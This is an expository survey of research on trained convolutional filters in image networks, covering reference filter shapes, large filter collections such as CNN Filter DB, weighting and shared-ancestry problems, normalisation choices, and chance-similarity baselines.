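# Surveys of trained convolutional filters: recurring shapes, how they are compared, and what they show

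## Convolutional filters and the shapes used to describe them

A convolutional neural network is a neural network used mainly on images. Its characteristic part is the filter, a small square grid of numbers that the network applies at every position of an image to pick out a local pattern, such as an edge or a spot. These numbers start random, and training adjusts them together with the network's other weights until the network does its task well. A large network has millions of filters. Several groups of researchers have collected many of these filters, sorted them by shape and asked whether the same shapes appear in networks that differ in design, training data or task.

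### Sliding a filter over an image

Take a patch of a grey image, four pixels high and six wide, dark (0) on the left and light (1) on the right, and a 3×3 filter with negative weights on one side and positive weights on the other:

```
patch            filter        output

0 0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1      0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1      0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1
0 0 0 1 1 1
```

Convolution starts with the filter over the top-left corner of the patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds the nine products. All nine pixels there are 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter's last column covers light pixels and the sum is 3. After another step, the middle column also covers light pixels, but its weights are 0, so the sum stays at 3. At the last position every pixel is 1, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0. The output is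 therefore large at the edge and zero elsewhere. An edge from light to dark would give −3, and a horizontal edge would give 0, because the two ends of each row would cancel.

The output is smaller than the patch because the filter has to fit inside it. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) show in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that a filter k pixels wide has (i − k) + 1 positions across an input i pixels wide. Here, that gives four positions across and two down. Many networks add a border of zeros around the input to keep the output the same size as the input.

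Training can find such a filter from an example of its output. *Convolutions for Images*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, demonstrates this with a filter of two weights that start at random values. The filter trains on a single image paired with the output that the edge filter (1, −1) gives for it, and after ten steps the weights are 1.04 and −0.93. The operation is strictly cross-correlation, since true convolution first flips the filter in both directions. The distinction hardly matters for learned filters, because training with true convolution would produce the same filter, flipped.

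### Channels, layers and units

A colour image consists of three grids of pixels, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of channels and outputs another stack, usually with many more than three. Each output channel is called a feature map, and its values for a particular image are called activations. The layer typically also adds a constant, the bias, to each output channel and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

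Only the first layer's filters act on pixels. Filters in later layers act on the previous layer's feature maps, and each value they produce depends on a wider area of the image, called its receptive field. With two 3×3 layers in a row, each output value of the second layer depends on a 5×5 area of the first layer's input.

In a standard convolution, a filter is a k×k grid of weights linking one input channel to one output channel, and each such pair has its own filter. To compute one output channel, the layer slides a different filter over each input channel and adds the resulting maps cell by cell. Dumoulin and Visin illustrate this with two input channels and three output channels, which takes six filters. A unit is one output channel and all the filters used to compute it.

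Papers use "filter" in different ways, which can mislead readers. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) uses "kernel" for a single grid and "filter" for the whole stack that makes one feature map. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) likewise calls the stack a "filter kernel" and the grids its slices. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, count single grids as filters, which is how a few hundred networks can yield over 1.4 billion of them. A layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 512 filters if a filter is a stack, and 262,144 if it is a single grid.

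### Standard, depthwise and pointwise convolution

A standard convolution filters each channel spatially and combines the channels in one step. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network for phones that uses a separate layer for each operation. A depthwise convolution first applies one filter to each channel, without mixing channels. A pointwise (1×1) convolution then makes each output channel a weighted sum of the input channels at the same position. A network that alternates the two is called depthwise-separable.

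The saving is large. For C input and C output channels, leaving out the biases, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, give k²C² weights for a standard layer and k²C + C² for a depthwise-separable one. With 512 channels this comes to:

| Layer | Weights | C = 512, k = 3 | C = 512, k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | k²C² | 2,359,296 | 12,845,056 |
| Depthwise | k²C | 4,608 | 25,088 |
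| Pointwise | C² | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Depthwise-separable, total | k²C + C² | 266,752 | 287,232 |

At k = 3 the separable version has about a ninth of the weights. Going from 3×3 to 7×7 filters adds some 20,000 weights to the separable version and more than ten million to the standard layer, so depthwise layers can use large filters with relatively few extra weights. The loss in accuracy from using separable convolutions can be small. Howard and colleagues' network scored 71.7% on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark with standard convolutions and 29.3 million parameters, and 70.6% with separable ones and 4.2 million.

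The split also makes filters easier to study. In a standard layer, each filter's output is summed with hundreds of others, so the shape of one filter reveals little about its unit. A depthwise filter has a channel to itself, and Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues point out in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that this makes it possible to inspect spatial filtering even deep in a network. A survey of MobileNet's depthwise filters covers nearly all of its spatial filtering but only 1.06% of its parameters. Pointwise layers hold 74.59%, and most of the rest are in the final classifier.

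### The reference shapes

Researchers describe a learned filter by comparing it with a few functions that have known formulas. In the formulas below, x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the filter's centre, and σ sets the width.

The plainest shape is the Gaussian blob, a smooth bump:

g(x, y; σ) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

At σ ≈ 0.85 pixels its values at the centre, sides and corners of a 3×3 grid stand in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Dividing by 16 makes the weights add up to 1:

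```
       1  2  1
1/16 · 2  4  2
       1  2  1
```

This filter replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and so blurs the image.

The first Gaussian derivative is the slope of the blob in one direction. Horizontally it is

gₓ(x, y; σ) = −(x / σ²) · g(x, y; σ)

and at the same σ, up to an overall factor, its grid is

```
1  0  -1
2  0  -2
1  0  -1
```

This is the edge filter of the first example with the opposite sign and a heavier middle row. The vertical derivative is the same grid turned on its side, and a weighted sum of the two gives an edge filter at any angle in between. Lindeberg and colleagues also use an off-centre version at the finest possible scale, a −1 beside a +1, whose midpoint lies half a cell from the middle of the grid.

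Differentiating once more gives the second Gaussian derivative:

gₓₓ(x, y; σ) = ((x² − σ²) / σ⁴) · g(x, y; σ)

A 3×3 grid cuts off much of the positive flanks of this function, so sampling the formula directly gives weights that do not cancel. The usual discrete stand-in is the row 1, −2, 1. With the rows weighted 1, 2, 1, as in the blob, it becomes

```
1  -2  1
2  -4  2
1  -2  1
```

This filter gives its strongest positive response to a thin dark vertical line on a light background. Its output is zero where brightness rises steadily from left to right. The output is positive on one side of a sharp edge and negative on the other.

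A difference of Gaussians (DoG) has no preferred direction. It is a narrow blob minus a wider one:

DoG(x, y) = g(x, y; σ₁) − g(x, y; σ₂), with σ₁ < σ₂

If the narrow blob is so narrow that it fits into the central cell, and the wide one is the 3×3 blob above, the result is

```
       -1  -2  -1
1/16 · -2  12  -2
       -1  -2  -1
```

A difference of Gaussians (DoG) subtracts a wide Gaussian blob from a narrow one. Its centre is positive and its surround negative, so the filter responds to a bright spot on a darker background. Reversing the signs gives a detector for dark spots. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) builds its "on-centre" and "off-centre" filters this way. Adding the horizontal and vertical second derivatives of a Gaussian gives the Laplacian of the Gaussian. A DoG closely matches the Laplacian's shape, with the sign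 reversed, when the wide blob is about 1.6 times as broad as the narrow one. *A Predictive Account of Cafe Wall Illusions Using a Quantitative Model* (2017) uses this ratio to model cells in the retina.

A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades out from the centre, the product of a Gaussian envelope and a cosine wave:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′ / λ + ψ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The angle θ turns the stripes, λ is their spacing, ψ shifts them sideways, and γ stretches or shortens the envelope along them. With upright stripes four pixels apart (θ = 0, λ = 4), no shift, a round envelope (γ = 1) and σ ≈ 1.7, a 5×5 grid reads

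```
-0.25  0  0.50  0  -0.25
-0.42  0  0.84  0  -0.42
-0.50  0  1.00  0  -0.50
-0.42  0  0.84  0  -0.42
-0.25  0  0.50  0  -0.25
```

This looks much like a second derivative with its sign reversed. Shifting the stripes by a quarter of their spacing gives the middle 3×3 cells a negative column, a column of zeros and a positive column, which is an edge filter again. On small grids, whether a filter is called a Gabor filter or a Gaussian derivative is therefore partly a matter of taste. The two differ more on larger grids, where a Gabor filter can hold several stripes of similar strength.

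Both families owe much of their standing to neuroscience, where they are the two main models of simple cells. These are neurons in the primary visual cortex with separate excitatory and inhibitory regions that balance each other in diffuse light. All the filters above except the blob have the same balance. Their weights add up to zero, so they give no response to an evenly lit patch. In *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, Lindeberg (2023) describes the Gabor model as more commonly used and the Gaussian derivative model, which he has helped to develop, as better founded because it follows from symmetry requirements. In his papers, "receptive field" usually means the filter itself, and "support region" means the area it covers.

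### The networks and the dataset

Most of the networks in these studies trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. A few designs recur:

- AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 and made deep convolutional networks popular. It uses standard convolutions, with large 11×11 filters in the first layer.
- InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, dates from 2014 and runs standard convolutions of several sizes side by side.
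- ResNet (2015) adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, a shortcut that makes very deep networks trainable. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the count of layers.
- MobileNet (2017) is depthwise-separable after its first layer. Google had brought out three versions by the time of *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020).
- EfficientNet (2019) is a depthwise-separable family whose larger members grow in depth, width and image resolution together.
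- ConvNeXt (2022) is a ResNet modernised with ideas from vision transformers, a rival type of image network. Its blocks use depthwise filters, usually 7×7, for all their spatial filtering.
- HorNet (2022) also has large depthwise filters, and multiplies feature maps together as well as adding them.

### Why read the weights

Researchers survey trained filters to find out whether separately trained networks learn the same shapes and, when they don't, what changes the mix. There was reason to expect some agreement, since Gabor-like filters are common in first layers and *Unveiling the Unseen* reports that depthwise filters fall into a few recurring patterns at every depth. Gavrikov and Keuper ask how much the distribution of filters shifts with the task, the training images, the architecture or the depth of the layer.

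They looked for such shifts in the weights instead of in the images, arguing that trained filters implicitly reflect the data behind them and are easier to obtain. Activations depend on the input, so any comparison of them depends on which images the researcher feeds in. It is hard to say which images would fairly test both a network trained on medical scans and one trained on photographs of animals. The weights stay the same whatever the input, and a researcher can compare them without running either network.

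A filter's weights specify an operation but not what the filter's input represents. The same edge filter in deep layers of two networks may mark the borders of fur in one and of lettering in the other, depending on the feature maps it receives. To find out which, a researcher has to run the networks on images and look at the activations.

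## Choosing models and extracting their filters

The largest published collection of filters is CNN Filter DB, which Gavrikov and Keuper released in 2022. It contains 1,464,797,156 3×3 filters from 21,436 layers of 647 networks. The networks come mainly from timm, a public library of image networks, and RobustBench, a leaderboard for networks designed to withstand deliberately altered images. The networks were trained on 71 datasets for 11 tasks, including classification, object detection and image generation. More than half (355) are classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet.

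### From networks to filters

Public networks come in the formats of several software frameworks. Gavrikov and Keuper converted each one to ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, so that a single procedure could find the convolutional layers and copy their weights. They stored the filters unprocessed, together with the depth of the layer and the network's name, task and training data. The download is 47 GB. Conversion to ONNX can merge a normalisation step into the convolution before it. This multiplies all the filters of a unit by the same number, which changes their scale and possibly their sign but not their shape.

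Some networks failed to load their trained weights. Gavrikov and Keuper could spot and remove these because random starting weights have a recognisable bell-shaped distribution. The check takes some judgement because the discriminators in the collection have nearly random-looking filters even after successful training. A discriminator is the part of a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

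The collection covers "regular" convolution layers, a term that here excludes only transposed convolutions, which usually enlarge feature maps. Depthwise layers are included. MobileNetV2, for example, contributes 7,232 filters, 7,136 from depthwise layers and 96 from its first layer.

The restriction to 3×3 filters excludes the 11×11 first layer of AlexNet and the 7×7 first layer of the usual ResNets, which contain some of the best-known Gabor-like filters. It also leaves only 224 filters from MobileNetV3 Small, because most of that model's depthwise layers are 5×5.

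Gavrikov and Keuper trained 89 of the 647 networks themselves, to see what happens to filters when a network is much larger than its task requires. They trained 18 designs, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, on five sets of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits), Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The only combination missing is AlexNet on CIFAR-100. All 89 networks were trained for 100 passes through the data with the same settings.

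These networks differ slightly from the published designs. Because the images are only 32 pixels wide, Gavrikov and Keuper reduced the pooling that shrinks feature maps and used no filters larger than 3×3. Their ResNet-18 for CIFAR has 192 more 3×3 filters than the ImageNet version because its first layer, with three input and 64 output channels, also uses 3×3 filters.

*An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) describes a 2021 version about a third of the size, with 524,563,289 filters from 13,015 layers of 391 networks, 264 of them ImageNet-1k classifiers. The later version has 65% more networks and 179% more filters, so the added networks were on average much larger. Many of them must have come from RobustBench, whose CIFAR networks alone hold about 730 million filters in the later version, more than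 the entire 2021 version.

### The depthwise collection

For *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024), Zahra Babaiee and colleagues gathered two pools of depthwise filters, one 5×5 and one 7×7, each with over a million filters. The 5×5 pool comes from MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, MixNet and a few related designs, and the 7×7 pool from ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt V2, HorNet, MogaNet and ConvMixer. All are public networks trained on ImageNet, some of them on a larger version with about 22,000 classes. The list of 7×7 networks also includes a ConvMixer that Babaiee and colleagues trained from difference-of-Gaussians shapes instead of random weights, so its filters are not evidence that training finds such shapes unaided.

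Babaiee and colleagues left out the first layer of each network. In the newer designs, this is a patch layer, a standard convolution that moves across the image in steps as wide as its filters, which divides the image into separate patches. Earlier work had already found Gabor-like filters there, and Babaiee and colleagues wanted to study the depthwise layers that follow. "All layers" in their work therefore means all depthwise layers.

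### What a filter count measures

If a survey simply pools its filters, a standard layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 512 times the influence of a depthwise layer with 512 channels, although both layers produce the same number of feature maps. The gap between whole networks is wider still:

| Network or layer | Filter size | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Depthwise layer, 512 channels | any | 512 |
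| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, all depthwise layers | 7×7 | 6,624 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3×3 | 7,232 |
| Standard layer, 512 to 512 channels | any | 262,144 |
| ResNet-50 | 3×3 | 1,257,472 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 3×3 | 29,560,880 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 3×3 | 46,075,952 |

A WideResNet is a ResNet with many more channels per layer. CNN Filter DB includes twelve WideResNet-70-16 networks and one WideResNet-106-16, which together supply 27% of its filters. All 13 come from RobustBench and were trained on CIFAR images. The 87 RobustBench networks for CIFAR supply half of the filters, while the ImageNet-1k classifiers make up 55% of the networks but supply only about 27% of the filters. An average over all 1.4 billion filters therefore reflects small-image networks trained for robustness at least as much as ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

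Pooling filters also gives more weight to deep layers, because most networks have more channels towards the end. In the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, the last four 3×3 layers hold 917,504 of the network's 1,220,608 filters, or 75%. The first four hold 16,384, or 1.3%.

### Weighting by network or by layer

One remedy is to calculate a result for each network and then average the results. Suppose that 10% of the filters in a WideResNet-70-16 and 50% of those in MobileNetV2 are blobs. With the networks' real filter counts, pooling all the filters gives 10.01% blobs, almost exactly the WideResNet's share, while averaging the two shares gives 30%.

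Both figures are correct, but the first is the chance that a filter drawn at random from the pool is a blob, while the second is the average share of blobs in a network. A claim that different designs learn the same shapes is about networks, so it needs the second kind of average or, preferably, a separate result for each network. For a question about depth, it makes more sense to calculate a result for each layer and compare layers at similar relative depths. A single average that counted every layer equally would give more weight to networks with many layers.

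A survey can get much the same effect by drawing equal numbers of filters from each network or layer. This discards most of a large network's filters, which matters little when there are millions. Small networks limit the sample size. Drawing 1,000 filters per network, for example, would exclude MobileNetV3 Small, which has fewer than that.

### Shared ancestry

Weighting counts every network as separate evidence, but many public networks are copies or descendants of others. Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on new data or at a different image size, and usually changes the weights only slightly. Two fine-tuned copies may therefore have similar filters only because they started from the same ones.

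The 7×7 list in *Unveiling the Unseen* has 54 entries, 40 of them ConvNeXt or ConvNeXt V2. Five are Base-size ConvNeXt networks that, judging by their names, come from only two original training runs. One network was trained on ImageNet-1k and is also listed in a version fine-tuned on larger images. The other was trained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet and is also listed in two versions fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, one of them on larger images. In the 5×5 list, three pairs of entries have identical results to two decimal places, which suggests that some weights appear twice under different names.

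CNN Filter DB has the same problem when filters are compared across tasks. Detection and segmentation networks usually extract features with a backbone, which is a classification network without its final layer. DETR, an object detector built on ResNet-50, contributes 1,257,472 filters, the same number as the ResNet-50 classifier, because all its 3×3 filters are in the backbone. Such backbones normally start from ImageNet weights, though the collection lists no pretraining data for DETR's. A close match between the DETR and ResNet-50 filters would therefore be weak evidence that detection and classification independently lead to the same filters.

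Survey statistics has a standard formula for the cost of such dependence. If N filters come in groups of m, and filters in the same group have a correlation of ρ in the property being measured, they carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent filters. CNN Filter DB averages about 2.26 million filters per network. With an assumed correlation of only 0.01, its 1.46 billion filters are worth some 65,000 independent ones, or about 100 per network. More filters from the same networks would hardly raise that number. The formula assumes groups of equal size that are independent of one another, so the very large WideResNets and the shared backbones reduce it further.

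When a survey includes networks known to be related, it can keep one per family or give the whole family the weight of a single network. Both methods require a record of which networks were derived from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) shows that such records exist on a large scale by mapping 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, as family trees that branch out from base models. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) files each fine-tuned network under the pretrained network it came from, and a filter collection could do the same.

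### Separating image type, task and design

Even unrelated networks can mislead if they differ in several ways at once. Gavrikov and Keuper sorted the training data in CNN Filter DB into 16 visual categories, but some categories contain very few networks or only one kind:

| Image type | Networks in CNN Filter DB |
|---|---|
| Plants | one classifier |
| Cars | one segmentation network |
| Thermal images | one object detector |
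| Fractals | two ResNet-50 classifiers |
| Astronomy | two GAN discriminators |
| Handwriting | 36 of the oversized classifiers trained for the collection |

If the astronomy filters look unusual, the cause could be the astronomy images or the fact that both networks trained on them are discriminators. Reweighting cannot separate these causes because the collection has no other kind of astronomy network. Gavrikov and Keuper's 2021 version had the same problem with super-resolution, the task of sharpening low-resolution images. The super-resolution filters differed from those for other tasks, but they all came from one network, which had an unusual type of layer that might have affected them.

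Varying one thing at a time avoids this problem. To study how training against misleading images changes filters, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 RobustBench networks with networks of the same designs trained without it, so differences in design could not explain the result. They released the filters separately as *CNN-Filter-DB-Robust* (2022). The 89 small-image networks in CNN Filter DB allow a similar comparison between datasets, since almost every design was trained on all five datasets with the same settings. This comparison cannot establish what happens with larger and more varied images, where the networks would have less spare capacity.

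### Repeated training

Training the same network twice on the same data also produces different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the images are chosen at random, using a number called the seed. A survey therefore needs several runs with different seeds to tell whether a difference between filters trained on two datasets is larger than this variation. Public model libraries rarely offer such runs, because most developers release only one trained version of a network.

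Gavrikov and Keuper trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed, and kept the weights from the best epoch of each run. The ten networks reached validation accuracies between 94.57% and 94.86%, and their filters had very similar distributions. MobileNetV2 varied more between runs, so the variation measured for one architecture does not apply to another. Training MobileNetV2 with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed its filters no more than changing the seed did.

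For the depthwise filters, Babaiee and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 with two seeds for 50 epochs each. In both runs, the mix of filter shapes across the layers was broadly similar to that in the public version. Two runs can reveal a large failure to replicate, but they give only one comparison for judging how much the mix normally varies between seeds. Repeat runs take far more compute on ImageNet than on CIFAR, which is probably why they are rarer.

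### Collections since 2025

No larger or more varied collection of filters appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Lindeberg and colleagues worked with eight filters derived from ConvNeXt-based networks, a narrower set than either of the older collections. More networks are now available, however. By May 2026 timm had about 1,700 pretrained vision models, according to *SEMASIA* (2026), a large dataset that stores the models' activations, not their filters.

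Hugging Face has many more models, but many are poorly documented. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) counts 22,055 models there for four vision tasks. About half of the models in its collection were trained on some version of ImageNet, and the other half come with no information about their training data. For 31.4%, the name does not reveal the architecture. Researchers could extract a huge number of filters from these models, but for many of them they could not tell which training data or architecture had produced the shapes.

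## Normalising filters and measuring similarity

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every image. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences to ignore before they measure how similar two filters are.

### Reordering and rescaling channels

Swapping two output channels of a layer, along with the filters that produce them, leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's filters are rearranged to match. A layer with 512 channels has 512! possible orders, so channel 7 of one network has no special relation to channel 7 of another. Rearranging the weights inside a filter, however, gives a different convolution, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out.

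Shortcuts like those in ResNet restrict how channels can be reordered. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that the layers these shortcuts join must all use the same channel order, because the shortcuts add together channels with the same index.

Networks with ReLU also allow rescaling. Multiplying a unit's filters and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), and dividing the weights that the next layer applies to that channel by c cancels the change. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) prove that, within a broad class of smooth rules for changing the weights, only reordering and positive rescaling preserve a ReLU network's output for every setting of the weights. Their result includes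 convolutional and residual networks. Particular settings allow other changes. For example, if the next layer ignores a channel, that channel's filter can have any shape.

In a depthwise layer, each filter has its own channel and can take any positive scale. Filters in a standard layer can't all be scaled independently, because each filter's factor is its output channel's factor divided by its input channel's factor. A layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 262,144 filters but only 1,024 channel factors. Scaling all the filters in a standard layer to the same size therefore discards real differences in how much each one contributes to its unit.

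### Sign flips and added constants

Whether another layer can make up for a reversed sign depends on what follows the filter:

| Next operation | Positive rescaling | Sign flip |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes, if the next layer compensates | no |
| tanh | no | yes, if the next layer compensates |
| GELU or SiLU | no | no |
| Batch normalisation | yes | yes, if its gain also changes sign |
| Layer normalisation across channels | only for all channels by the same factor | only for all channels together |

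ReLU rules out sign flips because it removes negative values, so negating its input doesn't simply negate its output. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) makes the same point about GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions similar to ReLU.

With batch normalisation, a filter's sign can be reversed without changing the layer's output. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method, which subtracts a channel's average, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and shift, usually just before the nonlinearity. Reversing the filter's sign reverses the sign of the normalised values, and reversing the gain's sign cancels this change. In a standard layer, all the filters of a unit have to change sign together.

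ConvNeXt is more sensitive to changes in a filter's sign or scale because its depthwise filters feed a layer normalisation, which uses the mean and spread of all the channels at each position. Flipping the sign of one filter or rescaling it shifts that mean and so slightly alters every other channel. With 96 to 768 channels per layer, as in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, one sign flip usually has only a small effect.

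Adding a constant to all of a filter's weights is a larger change. In general, the bias terms of the following layer cannot compensate for it, although Lindeberg and colleagues argue that they can. Adding 1 to every weight of the first edge filter in the introduction changes each row from −1, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 2. On the same patch, the output changes from 0, 3, 3, 0 to 0, 6, 9, 9. The differences are 0, 3, 6 and 9, the sums of the pixels under the filter, whereas a bias adds the same amount everywhere. A bias is enough only if the input has the same local average at every position. Otherwise, another channel would have to supply a matching blur of the same input for the next layer to subtract.

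### Three normalisations

Gavrikov and Keuper divide each filter by its largest absolute weight and leave all-zero filters unchanged. This discards the filter's overall magnitude but keeps the signs, so a blur still has only positive weights. It also makes a filter with weights of about a millionth look as strong as any other.

*Unveiling the Unseen* subtracts each filter's mean and scales the result to unit length, so that the squared weights add up to 1. This removes the filter's magnitude and mean, so the normalised filter no longer responds to evenly lit areas. Gavrikov and Keuper also centre the filters for the PCA in CNN Filter DB, but they subtract the average filter of the whole set, which preserves differences between the filters' means.

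Min-max scaling rescales each filter so that its smallest weight becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) used it in *Neural Echos* before sorting depthwise filters into three clusters. The scaling discards each filter's magnitude and zero level. It depends only on the smallest and largest weights, so a single outlier squeezes the other weights together.

There are also several ways to measure similarity. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two filters' weights. Cosine similarity multiplies the filters weight by weight, adds the products and divides by both filters' lengths:

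cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for filters that differ only by a positive scale factor, 0 for orthogonal filters and −1 for filters that point in opposite directions. The mean-centred version first subtracts each filter's mean, which makes it the correlation coefficient between the two filters' weights.

The blur and the centre-surround filter from the introduction show how much these choices matter. Without their common factor of 1/16, they are

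```
blur          centre-surround

1  2  1       -1  -2  -1
2  4  2       -2  12  -2
1  2  1       -1  -2  -1
```

Their products add up to 28 and their lengths are 6 and 12.81, so the cosine is 28 / (6 × 12.81) = 0.36. Centring shortens the blur to 2.75 and leaves the centre-surround filter unchanged, since its weights already add up to zero. The sum of products is still 28, and the mean-centred cosine is 28 / (2.75 × 12.81) = 0.80. The three normalisations give:

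| Normalisation | Blur: corner, side, centre | Centre-surround: corner, side, centre | Distance | Cosine | Mean-centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4 | −1, −2, 12 | 12.00 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Largest absolute weight | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | −0.08, −0.17, 1 | 1.49 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Zero mean, unit length | −0.28, 0.08, 0.81 | −0.08, −0.16, 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Min-max | 0, 0.33, 1 | 0.07, 0, 1 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

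Cosines can be compared across rows, but distances can't, because each normalisation gives them a different range. The cosines more than double after each filter's mean is subtracted. This centring makes the blur's corners negative, so it becomes a centre-surround filter like the other one. Before centring, only the blur responds to an evenly lit patch, and centring removes that difference.

Centring distorts large filters less. If both patterns sit in the middle of a 7×7 grid of zeros, their mean-centred cosine is only 0.39, because the blur's mean is spread over 49 cells. A survey can also record each filter's sum separately. *Unveiling the Unseen* does this for its clusters and finds, for example, much higher sums in cross-shaped filters than in the others.

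*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) claims that trained filters are mostly rescaled and shifted copies (ax + b) of a few shapes. Mean-centred cosine suits this claim because a perfect copy scores 1, or −1 if a is negative. But a high score does not show that the copy and the original have the same function in the network.

### Similarity by chance

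Even random filters have some similarity. A k×k filter has k² weights, and centring removes one degree of freedom, so centred filters of size 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 live in 8, 24 and 48 dimensions. Between random directions in d dimensions, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) treats the full distribution, from which the chance of passing any threshold follows:

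| Filter size | Dimensions | Standard deviation | Chance of a cosine above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 8 | 0.35 | 1 in 56 |
| 5×5 | 24 | 0.20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 7×7 | 48 | 0.14 | 1 in 92 million |

The same threshold is therefore much easier for small filters to pass by chance. For 3×3 filters, it would have to be about 0.995 to be as strict as 0.7 is for 7×7 filters.

*Unveiling the Unseen* counts a 7×7 filter as classified if its mean-centred cosine with the best-fitting template is above 0.7, but requires 0.8 for 5×5 filters, on the grounds that vectors in fewer dimensions tend to be closer in angle. The average angle between random vectors is in fact 90° in any number of dimensions, and only the spread grows as the number of dimensions falls. The higher threshold reduces the difference in chance matches between the two filter sizes but does not remove it. A random 5×5 filter passes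 0.8 against a single template about once in 1.3 million tries, about 70 times as often as a random 7×7 filter passes 0.7.

The more templates a filter is compared with, the more likely it is to match one by chance. With ten unrelated 3×3 templates, about one random filter in six would have a cosine above 0.7 with at least one. *Unveiling the Unseen* compares each filter with 10,000 templates, but these lie along a single continuous range of shapes, so many are nearly identical and together they give far fewer than 10,000 separate chances to match.

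### White noise and smoothed noise

The figures above are for white noise, in which every weight is independent of its neighbours. Gavrikov and Keuper use white-noise filters to set a threshold for layers that look untrained, which works because networks usually start from white noise. It is a poor baseline, or null, for deciding whether two networks have learned the same shapes, because neighbouring weights in trained filters are often similar, and any two sets of smooth filters will look more alike than two sets of white-noise filters.

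When 3×3 pieces are cut from white noise blurred with the 3×3 blob and then centred, about 68% of their variance lies in two patterns, a horizontal and a vertical edge filter. Without the blur, any two patterns at right angles to each other account for 25%. A survey could therefore find far more 3×3 edge filters than the white-noise null predicts, even if training had only made the filters smooth.

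The same blur also affects large filters. It raises the standard deviation of the cosine between random 7×7 filters from 0.14 to roughly 0.25, about the value expected in 16 dimensions rather than 48. If those 16 dimensions were all equally important, the chance of a cosine above 0.7 would rise from 1 in 92 million to about 1 in 1,100.

The fairest null has the same smoothness as the filters under study, preferably matched layer by layer. It can also match all the correlations between weights. Aygün, Aytar and Ekenel (2017) measured these correlations within clusters of 3×3 filters in *Exploiting Convolution Filter Patterns for Transfer Learning*. Matching them makes the test stricter but narrower, because it then detects only structure beyond the correlations. Filters that fail the test may still share correlations that training produced.

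### Matching filters or comparing distributions

Because channel order is arbitrary, comparing two layers filter by filter requires pairing them up first. The assignment problem is to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two layers have two filters each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Matching the most similar pair first joins A1 to B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.0. The best assignment joins A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, for a total of 1.6. If each A filter were matched to its nearest B filter, both would be matched to B1, leaving B2 unmatched. Standard algorithms find the best assignment in time that grows with the cube of the number of filters, which is manageable for a layer with hundreds of channels.

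Searching for the best match raises the similarity scores of random filters as well as trained ones. Among 512 random 3×3 filters, the closest one to a given random filter typically has a mean-centred cosine of about 0.86 with it, compared with about 0.42 for 7×7 filters. Random filters used as a baseline therefore have to go through the same matching procedure as the trained ones.

This kind of matching suits depthwise layers. In a standard layer, whole units have to be paired, and the order of their input channels depends on the pairing chosen in the previous layer, so the pairings for different layers have to be chosen together.

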